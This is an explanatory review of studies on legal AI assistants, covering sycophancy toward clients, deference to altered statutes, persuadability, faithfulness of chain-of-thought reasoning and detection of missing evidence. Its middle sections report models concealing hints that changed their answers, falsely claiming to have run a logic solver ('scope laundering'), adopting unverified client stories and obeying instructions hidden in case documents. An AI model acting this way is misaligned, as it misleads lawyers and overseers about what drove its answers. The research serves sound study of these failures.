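GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models. It scored 0.84 out of 1 for collecting the facts but only 0.58 for handling them correctly in the memo, which could mean keeping the client's version, correcting it, or noting that the evidence was weak. It scored 0.93 for making claims that the interview supported, but those claims could still be false because the client could be wrong.

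Zhang and colleagues found a failure they call "legal sycophancy", in which a model accepts the client's unverified story and turns it into legal analysis that favors the client. In their example, the model asks questions that invite the client to confirm their own theory about why something is legally invalid, then repeats the theory in the memo without support. Models also did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk, the clients who most need a lawyer to ask good questions.

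The models in DLawBench had no case documents to consult, so their low scores are partly due to questions they failed to ask. An assistant with the whole record could compare the client's story with the evidence. But lawyers often include the client's story in their requests. A lawyer who writes "Find the emails that show my client asked for light duty in March" is assuming that such emails exist and that March is the right month. DLawBench gives lawyers a reason to worry that a model will accept these assumptions, but it does not show how often a model would do so when a document in the record contradicts them.

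### How much depends on what the lawyer supplies

An assistant can also defer to the documents it receives. To test this, Molfetta and colleagues used AI to generate 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect each other, such as whether one act repeals another. Models answered the questions without any documents, then with the correct legal texts, and then with texts in which another AI model had changed details, such as effective dates and exceptions, to suggest a wrong answer. The instructions allowed the models to disregard material that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

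| Model | Correct without documents | Correct with accurate texts | Correct with altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would give a score of about 25 percent. The two stronger models scored well below that when given the altered texts. The researchers argue that models are especially deferential in law, where so much depends on authoritative texts. Their medical comparison supports this for GPT-OSS 120B, which still answered 54.8 percent of medical questions correctly when given misleading material. The comparison gives much less support for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered only 18.8 percent correctly.

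It is also debatable how much of this is a fault. Lawyers generally want an assistant to follow the documents rather than its memory, and a model can't easily tell that someone has changed a date in a statute. It has even less information to check a case record against. If the file contains an outdated leave policy that looks official, the assistant may base its answer on that policy and cite it accurately, so the lawyer has to know which policy was in force.

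Legal arguments can influence an AI model's answer even when the facts stay the same. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side. The researchers then tested 20 AI models or settings as judges, which decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

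The researchers assigned the arguing models to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference. When the strongest model faced the weakest, it won between 63 percent and just over 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge.

The lowest figure isn't necessarily the best. Good judges should respond to good arguments, especially in cases this close, and a model could seem hard to persuade only because it can't tell strong arguments from weak ones. But if a lawyer pastes a polished draft of her brief into an assistant and asks which side should win, she should expect the draft's quality to influence the answer.

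While recording the decisions, Suttle and Lillis also noticed that a model's choice of winner occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning it had just written, which a lawyer who read only the last line would miss.

The choice of model and small changes to the instructions can also affect the answer. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, gave several models identical scenarios about efficient breach, in which a party would do better by breaking a contract and paying damages than by keeping it. One model recommended breach in 3.9 percent of its answers, while another did so every time. Telling a model to "act as an attorney" made some families of models more likely to recommend breach and others less likely. Some disagreement is reasonable here, because whether to break a contract is partly a question of values. Whether a text message is in the file is a question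 of fact, though whether it counts as a request for accommodation may depend more on how the question is framed.

### What a score means for one answer

A benchmark score is an average. Like the result of a lawyer's own test, it applies to a new case only if the questions and documents are similar to those tested. Even then, a lawyer can't tell from a score of 95 percent whether a particular answer is among the 5 percent that are wrong. The score is more useful for choosing between tools or deciding how much checking a type of task needs.

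Some scores also overstate what a model can do, because multiple-choice tests supply answer options and a lawyer's questions about a case record don't. Molfetta and colleagues removed the questions from three standard sets of multiple-choice law questions, leaving only the answer options. Gemini 2.5 Flash still picked the correct answer about 65 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when it could read the questions.

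Overall accuracy can be especially misleading when an assistant says that evidence is absent. Suppose an assistant finds 90 percent of the existing evidence it is asked about and never invents any. A lawyer asks it 200 questions about whether the record contains particular evidence. The table shows how the results depend on how often the evidence exists.

| | Evidence exists for 100 questions | Evidence exists for 160 questions |
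|---|---|---|
| Evidence missed | 10 | 16 |
| Correct "no evidence" answers | 100 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 92% |
| Share of "no evidence" answers that are wrong | 9% (10 of 110) | 29% (16 of 56) |

The assistant finds evidence equally well in both columns, and its overall accuracy barely changes, but its "no evidence" answers are about three times as likely to be wrong in the second column. Much of litigation may resemble the second column, because lawyers often ask about evidence that a client or witness has led them to expect. If the warehouse worker tells her lawyer that she texted her supervisor about lighter work, the lawyer should trust a "no evidence" answer much less than if nobody had mentioned a text, regardless of the assistant's benchmark score.

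## Experiments on whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A model's stated reasoning can be about as good when its answer is wrong as when it is right, as GPT-5.4's was on the human rights cases. Accuracy tests therefore don't show whether the stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they produced the answer.

To test whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer, researchers change something and see whether the answer and the explanation change too. Asking the model wouldn't settle the question, because its reply would just be another explanation.

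### How the tests work

Suppose an assistant says that the warehouse worker's text message was not a request for accommodation because it never mentions a disability. A researcher could add the word "disability" to the message and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the missing word probably didn't decide it.

She could also leave the message unchanged and tell the assistant that a senior partner thinks the worker did make a request. If the assistant now agrees with the partner but cites only the wording of the message to explain its new answer, the explanation omits something that influenced the answer. Or she could delete a sentence from the model's chain of thought and have the model answer again from the rest.

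Two papers from 2023 are the usual starting points for this research. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues added cues to the prompt that could sway the answer, such as always putting the correct option in the same position. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent when the cue pointed to wrong answers, and their explanations never mentioned the cue. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues changed the written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. They found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied considerably from task to task.

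Later work combines or adapts these methods. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that alters a model's reasoning, counts the reasoning as faithful only if it takes the same position as the answer and influences the answer. A reader can sometimes see that the reasoning and answer conflict, as when models in the persuasion study picked a winner that contradicted the reasoning they had just written, but cannot tell by reading whether the reasoning influenced the answer.

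*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) applies the approach to money-laundering cases, which are closer to a lawyer's work. Its test removes a piece of evidence the model has cited and checks whether the model revises its explanation and citations. A system that only retrieved documents scored 0.57, while one that also checked its answers against altered versions of the case scored 0.76.

### Hints that models followed without saying so

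Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, often leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

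In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. He gave them 498 academic questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, the grader, judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent.

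Models acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. They did so 79.4 percent of the time when the hint was a claim that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9 percent when it was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and 35.5 percent when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Lawyers often give assistants hints like the last two, by saying what they think the evidence shows or by returning to a question the assistant has already answered.

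But these percentages depend heavily on the grading. Young also used a looser method, which accepted any chain of thought containing words such as "professor said". By that method, models acknowledged the professor's opinion 97.3 percent of the time, more than any other hint. A model can mention the professor, appear to work through the problem independently, and arrive at the professor's answer. Whether that counts as disclosure depends partly on the definition. DeepSeek-R1's rate was also higher in Young's study, at 74.8 percent compared with 39 percent in the earlier one. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, different grading and possible changes to the model.

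References to the hint often appeared in a model's chain of thought but not in its final answer. Using a rough keyword count, Young found them in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but answers to multiple-choice questions may simply be too short to mention much. A lawyer who sees only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgments, and one who sees a summary of the thinking can't be sure that it includes them.

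Hint experiments are also limited because they work only when a hint changes the model's answer, which happens less often with newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point this out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model that ignores every planted hint might still give misleading accounts of how it weighed real evidence, and these experiments would not detect it. The paper quotes Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated tests of faithful reasoning.

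### Deleting a step from the reasoning

Researchers can also test stated reasoning without a hint. In *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had ten models reason step by step through four kinds of task. They then removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They also gave the models each sentence on its own, and the sentences in shuffled order.

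On 486 medical exam questions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an average of 5.8 steps and got 93.4 percent of the answers right. Deleting a step changed its answer 1.7 percent of the time. When the model saw just one of its steps, it still gave the original answer 88.9 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.1 and 95.1 percent. Basu and Chakraborty call this kind of reasoning "decorative" and argue that the explanations describe reasoning the models didn't perform.

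The results don't establish that much, because a reasoning step can be used without being necessary. Suppose a judge finds that a manager knew about an injury, and relies on the manager's email, a nurse's note and a co-worker's testimony. The finding would stand if any one of them were removed, but that wouldn't show that the judge had ignored all three.

Basu and Chakraborty reply to this objection that if a model really had several routes to an answer, each route should combine at least two observations, so a single step shouldn't be enough. That is reasonable for a long calculation but less convincing for evidence, where one email can prove that a manager knew something.

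The single-step test has another problem. The model must still have been given the question and its options, since one sentence about a patient's blood count isn't enough to pick option B. It could therefore have answered the question without using the step. To tell whether it used the step, the researchers needed to run the test with all the steps removed, and they report no such run. They do acknowledge that their figures for decorative reasoning may be upper bounds.

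Their results in mathematics suggest that a model's ability explains part of the pattern. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs, and their owner uses 7 and sells the rest for $2 each. When the researchers removed the subtraction from the reasoning of a very small model, its answer went from $18 to $32. Claude Opus 4.6 still answered $18, perhaps because it could easily redo the subtraction. Barez and colleagues describe research suggesting that models often have several internal routes to the same answer, and that one can take over when another is blocked.

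The models did not all behave the same way. Deleting a step changed MiniMax-M2.5's answer 37.1 percent of the time when it judged whether film reviews were positive, but less often in mathematics. Faithfulness on one task is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness on another. Basu and Chakraborty did not test legal analysis.

Even with these doubts, the study is a good reason not to assume that every sentence of a detailed explanation helped produce the answer. If a lawyer finds that the assistant misread a deposition in one step, the conclusion may still be right, and the assistant may give the same answer with a new explanation after she corrects the step.

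### Swapping the legal authority

In legal writing, the most important stated reason is often an authority, such as a statute, treaty article or precedent. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether models' verdicts depended on the authority they named. They prompted seven open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to reason step by step, name the authority they relied on, and give a verdict.

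The researchers then kept the facts the same and changed the legal authority. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical correspondence without consent. One version of the question is about Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and the other is about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 but probably not of Article 3.

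The study used about 30 cases per condition from four sets of legal material. "Authority" is a loose term for some of these sets. In the Supreme Court set, the model decided whether an opinion was mainly about a given subject, such as criminal procedure, which is closer to classifying the opinion than to applying a law.

| Material | What the researchers changed | Answers that changed, all cases | Answers that changed when the correct answers differed |
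|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | The treaty article | 31.0–65.5% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | The subject area | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| ContractNLI (confidentiality agreements) | The contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| CaseHOLD (US court decisions) | The name of the cited case | 0.0–21.7% | Not applicable |

Each range runs from the lowest model's result to the highest, and the last column covers fewer models for the two sets of court cases. Across all the material, models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 percent of their outputs. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming the right authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it.

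The conclusion is sound, but the percentages are easy to misread because two authorities can justify the same verdict. A model that applies both correctly will often give the same answer twice. The correct answers differed for only 12 of the 30 contracts, so a perfect model would have changed its answer 40 percent of the time. The models changed theirs slightly more often.

The last column of the table is therefore more informative, because a perfect model would score 100 percent there. All the models scored well below that. But when the correct answers differ and a model gives the same one twice, one of its answers must be wrong, so these figures measure legal mistakes as well as unfaithful reasoning. A model that applied Article 3 but misunderstood it would look the same in these figures as one that never used it.

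CaseHOLD produced the lowest figures and, in some ways, the weakest evidence. Each question contains an excerpt from a court decision that cites a case, and the model chooses the cited case's holding from five options. The researchers replaced only the case's name, using "Doe v. Roe" instead. The right holding stays the same, and the rest of the excerpt may be enough to identify it. A lawyer could also answer with the name blacked out, and that wouldn't mean she was ignoring precedent. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the name may be redundant.

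Some of the changes also reflected instability in the models' verdicts. The researchers tested this on one pair of treaty articles, where rewording the question without altering its meaning changed 13.8 to 23.3 percent of verdicts across five models. Swapping the articles changed 31.0 to 58.6 percent for the same models, so the authority did seem to matter beyond the wording. But in the human rights cases, a placeholder authority with no legal standing changed more verdicts than the real article did for two of the five models. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 30 cases. The 31.0 percent figure has a 95 percent confidence interval from 13.8 to 48.3 percent.

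The experiment doesn't show that the models decided first and added the authority afterwards, as the title suggests. The researchers used a model's internal activity to estimate its leaning at the end of each sentence. In the human rights cases, the leaning never settled before the model first named the article. That may mean little, since models usually repeated the article from the question in their first sentence.

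The prompt also required the models to name an authority, which partly explains the high naming rates. An assistant that cites a case without being told to might behave differently. The study included no frontier commercial models, although size alone did not close the gap. The 70-billion-parameter model changed 76.7 percent of its answers on Supreme Court opinions, the highest rate in the study, but only 40 percent on human rights cases. A smaller model trained for legal reasoning did no better overall than the general-purpose ones, though the researchers had to reconstruct it from incomplete published files. In a separate test, the models often followed instructions hidden in the case documents.

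A correct citation shows that the assistant can name the relevant law, but it is weak evidence that the assistant applied that law to the facts. The lawyer still has to apply the law to the facts herself.

### Sound legal inference and strict logic

If stated reasons are hard to trust, one remedy might be to make an assistant prove its conclusions. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) examines the use of formal logic with models and legal documents. It uses ContractNLI, which pairs passages from real confidentiality agreements with statements that the passage may or may not support.

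In formal logic, a passage entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the passage is, and contradicts it if the two can't both be true. Otherwise the pair is neutral. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by these definitions, and 71 changed from entailed to neutral.

One passage applied to all information disclosed, regardless of "the way or form" of disclosure. Most lawyers would agree that this covers spoken information, but the researchers labelled the statement that confidential information may include "verbally conveyed information" as neutral, because the passage doesn't say that speech is a form of disclosure. In another example, a recipient may use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This doesn't mean that the agreement states that purpose, and assuming that it does could matter in a dispute.

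Even people trained in formal reasoning found it hard to decide whether a passage entailed a statement or fell just short. Two annotators agreed on 81 percent of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about this distinction.

The warehouse worker's message has the same kind of gap. "Is there anything at the front desk?" does not logically entail that she asked for a change in her duties because of a medical condition, though a lawyer would readily argue that she did, since the sentence before it mentions her doctor's lifting limit. An assistant that reports "no evidence of a specific request" may be applying a standard close to strict entailment, while one that reports a request has added an assumption. Civil courts decide facts on probabilities and reasonable inferences, so strict entailment is the wrong standard for the case, but checking for it helps identify the assumption,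 which the other side will probably attack.

Wang and colleagues also tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models translated each pair into logical formulas, and a program called a solver determined what followed from them. In a separate condition, the researchers asked the models to give the classification the solver would produce. The models often reported "entailed" or "contradicted", as though they had run the solver, when the real solver returned "neutral". The researchers call this "scope laundering". It occurred in 15.3 percent of cases for the least affected model and 52.5 percent for the most affected, although the higher figure falls to 28.6 percent when invalid inputs are excluded.

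This is unusually clear evidence of unfaithfulness, because the researchers could compare the method the models described with the result of actually using it. A legal assistant might similarly write that it had "reviewed all 4,000 pages" when the software had retrieved 50 passages. A lawyer can sometimes check such a claim against the search log.

Yet all five models were more accurate when they only appeared to use the solver than when they actually ran it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0 percent without running the solver and 74.5 percent with it, partly because the solver depended on formulas and computer code that the models often got wrong. Since the answers with false accounts of the method were more accurate in this experiment, a lawyer might ask whether the account matters.

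### Does faithfulness matter to a lawyer?

Courts ask whether the evidence and the law support a lawyer's argument, not how she thought of it. She may have started with the result her client wanted and worked backwards. Judges themselves may reach a decision before they write the opinion that justifies it, and an appeals court reviews the opinion without investigating how the judge reached the decision. It seems odd to hold software to a stricter standard.

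Barez and colleagues describe a legal version of this view, in which a model might find relevant precedents by some shortcut and then explain them through standard legal principles. The explanation would misdescribe how the model found the precedents, but a lawyer could still verify and use it. They answer that such explanations can encourage too much trust and hide biases in how the model works.

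A lawyer doesn't need to know whether the stated reasons produced the answer if she can check every premise and see that the conclusion follows. Suppose an assistant says that a notice was late because the contract allowed 30 days, the period began on March 1, and the notice arrived on April 15. The lawyer can read the clause, confirm both dates and count the days. Even if the model guessed the answer from the tone of the letters, the argument is just as sound. Most of the faithfulness research therefore has little bearing on a short answer like this.

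Whether the stated reasons produced the answer matters more when the lawyer checks only part of it. Suppose a memo has 40 factual statements and she has time to check eight. If she picks the eight at random, she learns something about the other 32, however the model produced them. But she will more likely let the explanation guide her. If the assistant says that its conclusion rests mainly on a sign-in sheet, she'll check the sign-in sheet. If the conclusion really came from an assumption in her question, she will have checked evidence that didn't decide the answer, and not the assumption that did.

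A selective account can also pass a check of every statement in it. Suppose the employer's lawyer mentions in her prompt that, according to her client, the worker never asked for lighter duties. The assistant returns five accurate quotations that fit the client's story. Each citation supports its sentence, but nothing in the answer shows that the client's story influenced which quotations the assistant chose. A faithful explanation would have disclosed that influence and given the lawyer a reason to look for evidence against the client's story.

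The comparison with judges also weakens when the lawyer moves on to another case. A published opinion can bind later courts, so its reasons have consequences even if they didn't produce the original decision, but an assistant isn't bound by the reasons it gave before. If its stated reason for treating one message as a request was that the sender mentioned a medical restriction, a lawyer can expect it to treat a similar message the same way only if that reason reflects how it behaves.

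The study by Mayne and colleagues tests this kind of prediction. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other AI models then predicted what each model would say about a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the remaining error the explanation removed:

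(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 points of error, or 30 percent. The actual reductions ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so the explanations contained information about how the models would behave. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar experiment that included human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

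Much of that benefit came from having any plausible explanation for the answer. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped almost as much. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations removed 35.9 percent of the error, and the substitutes removed 31.7 percent. The difference suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decision-making that an outsider couldn't guess, but not much.

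In 5 to 15 percent of cases, the explanations also misled all five predicting models into giving the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that it would avoid active measures when the numbers on each side were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Mayne and colleagues mostly used short profiles with a few listed features, and the new cases differed from the originals in at most two of those features. Two employment files differ in thousands of ways, so a lawyer who relies on a tool's explanation of one file to predict how it will analyze another is making a much harder prediction than those in the study.

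## Tests of whether AI can tell that something is missing

A lawyer can check an AI assistant's claim that the record contains something by opening the cited passage, but no single passage can confirm that something is missing. Suppose the assistant says that a 4,000-page record contains no accommodation request. It may cite a few documents it examined, such as a personnel file with no accommodation form in it, but these can't show that the other pages don't mention a request, so the claim's reliability depends on how well the assistant searched the whole record.

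### How a search can miss one text message

In a message to her supervisor, the warehouse worker mentions her doctor's lifting limit and asks, "Is there anything at the front desk?" An assistant could make a mistake about this message at five points.

The message may not be in the file. If the employer's lawyers collected company email but not the supervisor's texts, no assistant can find a message that exists only in the texts. The answer "The record contains no request" would then cover only the email.

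If the message exists only as a screenshot, the software may have no searchable text for it. Anyone who opens the page can read it, so a lawyer may not suspect a problem.

The software then has to find the message among the other documents. The message shares no important word with a search for "request for accommodation." Many tools also search by meaning, which could connect a doctor's lifting limit with accommodation. But an employment file of this size probably contains handbooks, training slides and blank forms that use the word "accommodation" repeatedly. If a tool analyzes at most 50 documents, as Everlaw's Deep Dive does, these could make up all 50, leaving out the message.

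Even if the model reads the message, it may not recognize its meaning. Out of context, "Is there anything at the front desk?" could be about a parcel.

Finally, the model may interpret the message correctly but apply the wrong legal test. Better scanning or searching won't prevent this, because the model can make the mistake even after reading every page.

### When does a message count as a request?

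The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for workers with disabilities, unless doing so would cause undue hardship. Usually the duty begins when the worker asks. Under 2002 guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Act's employment provisions, the worker has to let the employer know that she needs a change at work for a reason related to a medical condition. She can do this in plain English, aloud or in writing, without mentioning the Act or the phrase "reasonable accommodation".

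In one of the EEOC's examples, an employee who tells a supervisor that medical treatments are making it hard to get to work on time has requested an accommodation. In another, an employee who asks to replace an uncomfortable chair has not, because the employee doesn't connect the chair with a medical condition. The warehouse worker's message looks more like the first example, since it gives a medical reason and asks about different work.

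Courts don't have to follow the guidance, but some take a similar view. In *Taylor v. Phoenixville School District* (1999), a school secretary had gone into hospital with bipolar disorder, and her son told the district that she would need accommodations when she came back. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that a request needs no particular form and can come from someone acting for the employee, as long as the employer has enough information to know about both the disability and the wish for an accommodation.

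Other appeals courts have used stricter language. The First Circuit, in *Reed v. LePage Bakeries* (2001), required a request to be sufficiently direct and specific. The Fifth Circuit, in *Taylor v. Principal Financial Group* (1996), an unrelated case, held that an employee must identify the disability and the resulting limitations, and suggest an accommodation, when these are not obvious to the employer. The worker's message states a limitation and suggests the front desk, but it doesn't name a condition. A judge in Philadelphia might therefore accept a message that a judge in Houston would reject.

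The Second Circuit held in *Brady v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2008) that an employer can have a duty to accommodate an obvious disability even if the employee doesn't ask. In such cases, a correct finding that the employee made no request might not end the claim.

The assistant's sentence, "no evidence that the plaintiff made a specific request for accommodation", is true if it means that none of her messages contains the words "request" or "accommodation". But she mentioned the front desk, so it is doubtful as a claim that she never suggested a particular change. At summary judgment, the court must draw reasonable inferences in her favor and ask whether a reasonable jury could find that she made a request. By that standard, the assistant's sentence is probably wrong in the Third Circuit, even though its word search was accurate.

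She would still have to prove the rest of her case, including that a lifting limit lasting until March reflects a disability. An assistant might give "no request" as its reason when its conclusion actually depended on the disability question, and the lawyer would then look at the wrong part of the law.

### Pointing to an absence of evidence

A claim that evidence is missing carries unusual weight at summary judgment because the side making it may not have to prove it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Celotex Corp. v. Catrett* (1986). Catrett sued in 1980, alleging that her husband had died from exposure to asbestos products made or distributed by Celotex and other companies. Celotex asked for summary judgment, arguing that she had produced no evidence that he was exposed to its products. A divided appeals court ruled against Celotex because the company had offered no evidence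 that he was not exposed.

The Supreme Court rejected that requirement. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California explained in a later order that a party without the burden of proof at trial doesn't have to disprove its opponent's claim and can meet its initial burden by "pointing out" that evidence is absent. A party with the burden of proof must establish every essential element. In an accommodation case, both sides can use *Celotex*. The employer can point to a lack of evidence that the worker asked for a change, and the worker can point to a lack of evidence of undue hardship, which the employer generally has to prove.

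Justice White, whose vote the majority needed, wrote separately that a bare assertion that the plaintiff has no evidence is not enough. Catrett had in fact answered Celotex's "no evidence" motion, the best known in American law, with three documents, which Celotex called inadmissible hearsay. The Supreme Court sent the case back, and the appeals court found enough evidence for a trial, so the motion failed after years of argument over whether the existing evidence could count.

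If an assistant wrongly reports that the message is missing, the employer's motion can fail, or the worker's own lawyer can drop a valid claim. If both lawyers use similar assistants that miss the message for the same reason, neither may catch the other's mistake. The employer's lawyer moves for summary judgment, and the worker's lawyer searches the file and finds nothing to cite in her response. Under Rule 56, the judge need consider only the materials the parties cite, so he could grant the motion without error even though the message is in the file.

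### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, June 2025) is a simple test of whether models notice when something is missing. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. They then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked them to list what was missing.

They scored the lists with a measure called F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the listed items that really were missing:

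F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a poem has lost 10 lines, and a model lists 12 lines as missing, 8 of them correctly. Its recall is 80 percent, its precision is 67 percent, and its F1 score is 73 percent. Recall alone would be a poor measure because a model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole poem.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, averaged 69.6 percent. It scored 96.0 percent on numbers, 72.7 percent on poems and 40.0 percent on code. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, with an average of 71.2 percent. These scores are low for a task that, as Fu and colleagues point out, a simple program could do perfectly.

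Models were much better at spotting additions than deletions. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter, three models scored about 99.5 percent on poems and at least 86.2 percent on code. Deletions were harder to find when there were fewer of them, which is a bad sign for a case that depends on one missing message.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs other pieces of the text as it processes each new piece. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves the model nothing to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without its reasoning mode rose from 66.9 to 83.3 percent, and its score on code rose from 35.7 to 64.9 percent.

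The result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Markers also show where each gap is and how many there are, which would help a person too. A lawyer couldn't use this remedy, because anyone who knew where to put the markers would already know what was missing.

Newer models seem to do very well on part of the test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about a standard format for describing AI tests, includes a rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, which scored about 98.6 percent on poems and 100 percent on numbers, but only between 23 and 45 percent on code. The rerun tested whether an AI agent could rebuild the test from a description, so the scores are a rough guide to the model's ability. The benchmark's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed the original 2025 models at the top in June 2026.

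For lawyers, the test's main limitation is that the models had the complete original beside the shortened copy. Lawyers with two versions of a contract also have both texts, but they should use ordinary comparison software. When a lawyer asks whether a file contains a request, there is no complete version to compare it with. Fu and colleagues did not test legal documents, though they expected other fields and subtler kinds of absence to be harder.

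Models can also struggle to produce a complete list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an item belongs in a set of acceptable answers with how well they list the whole set. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 out of 1 at judging in one kind of problem. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing, and Opus scored 0.08 lower. When the models were allowed to reason, the gap closed or nearly closed on the algorithmic problems. These results suggest that models can judge whether one message is a request more easily than they can list every request in a set of messages, at least when they answer without much reasoning.

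### Omissions in doctors' notes

The most thorough test of omissions in professional documents comes from medicine. AI "scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Three published audits found that omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the errors in these notes. Companies often check the notes with an AI judge, a second model that compares the note with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these judges notice what a note leaves out.

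The researchers first had to make notes with known errors. They used models to list the facts in each transcript, checked the lists, and corrected the notes against them. Then they made 500 pairs, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact in 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202.

The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, varying its instructions, the form of its answer and how many times they asked it. A judge given both notes in a pair should score the flawed one lower. With ties counted as half, the eight versions did so 79 to 94 percent of the time for additions and alterations, and 50 to 63 percent of the time for omissions. Random guessing would achieve 50 percent.

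In real use, an AI judge is given only one note. The best version that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of the correct ones, so its warnings are nearly useless. Telling the AI judges to check for missing information produced more flags on both kinds of note. Asking eight times barely helped, and software that rewrote the prompt automatically helped just as little.

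A different procedure worked better. One model listed the important facts in the transcript, about 38 per consultation, without seeing the note. Another model checked the list and graded each fact's importance. A judge then decided, yes or no, whether each fact was in the note, and the system flagged any note that lacked a critical fact. This procedure caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the correct ones. When a single prompt told a model to follow the same steps and the model had enough room to reason, it caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent.

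The list accounted for only part of the improvement. An ordinary judge that was given the list but still asked for one overall score ranked 63 percent of the omission pairs correctly, up from 57 percent without the list. When the judge answered separately for each fact, the figure was 79 percent. Extra reasoning raised the ordinary judge's accuracy to only 67 percent.

These are large improvements from a very low starting point, but the better method still missed almost two-thirds of the flawed notes. Both methods did especially badly when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading. Of those 57 omissions, the single prompt caught 4 and the longer procedure caught none. A doctor who didn't know which system had given which answer agreed with the longer procedure on all ten disputed notes they reviewed, but that doctor also co-wrote the study.

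The closest legal equivalent to the medical note is a deposition summary, with the transcript as its source. A lawyer could have one model list the testimony that matters, then have another check whether the summary includes it. The medical result is a good reason to try this, but a deposition can be far longer than a medical consultation, and which testimony matters depends on the claims in the case.

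The method works less well for determining whether a 4,000-page record contains a request, because it begins by listing the facts in the source, and that list could omit the text message. The more useful lesson for such a record is to replace one open question with many yes-or-no questions. An assistant could answer, for each message, whether it mentions a medical limit and whether it asks about different work. Some answers could still be wrong, but the assistant would have to answer both questions about the message to the supervisor instead of passing over it.

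Human reviewers also miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Unlike the AI judges, the doctors caught omissions at about the same rate as other errors.

### When is "not found" enough for "no"?

If an assistant finds no texts about lifting in a complete list of the worker's messages, it may be justified in concluding that "she never texted about lifting." But it should answer that it doesn't know if it has read only the top 50 search results.

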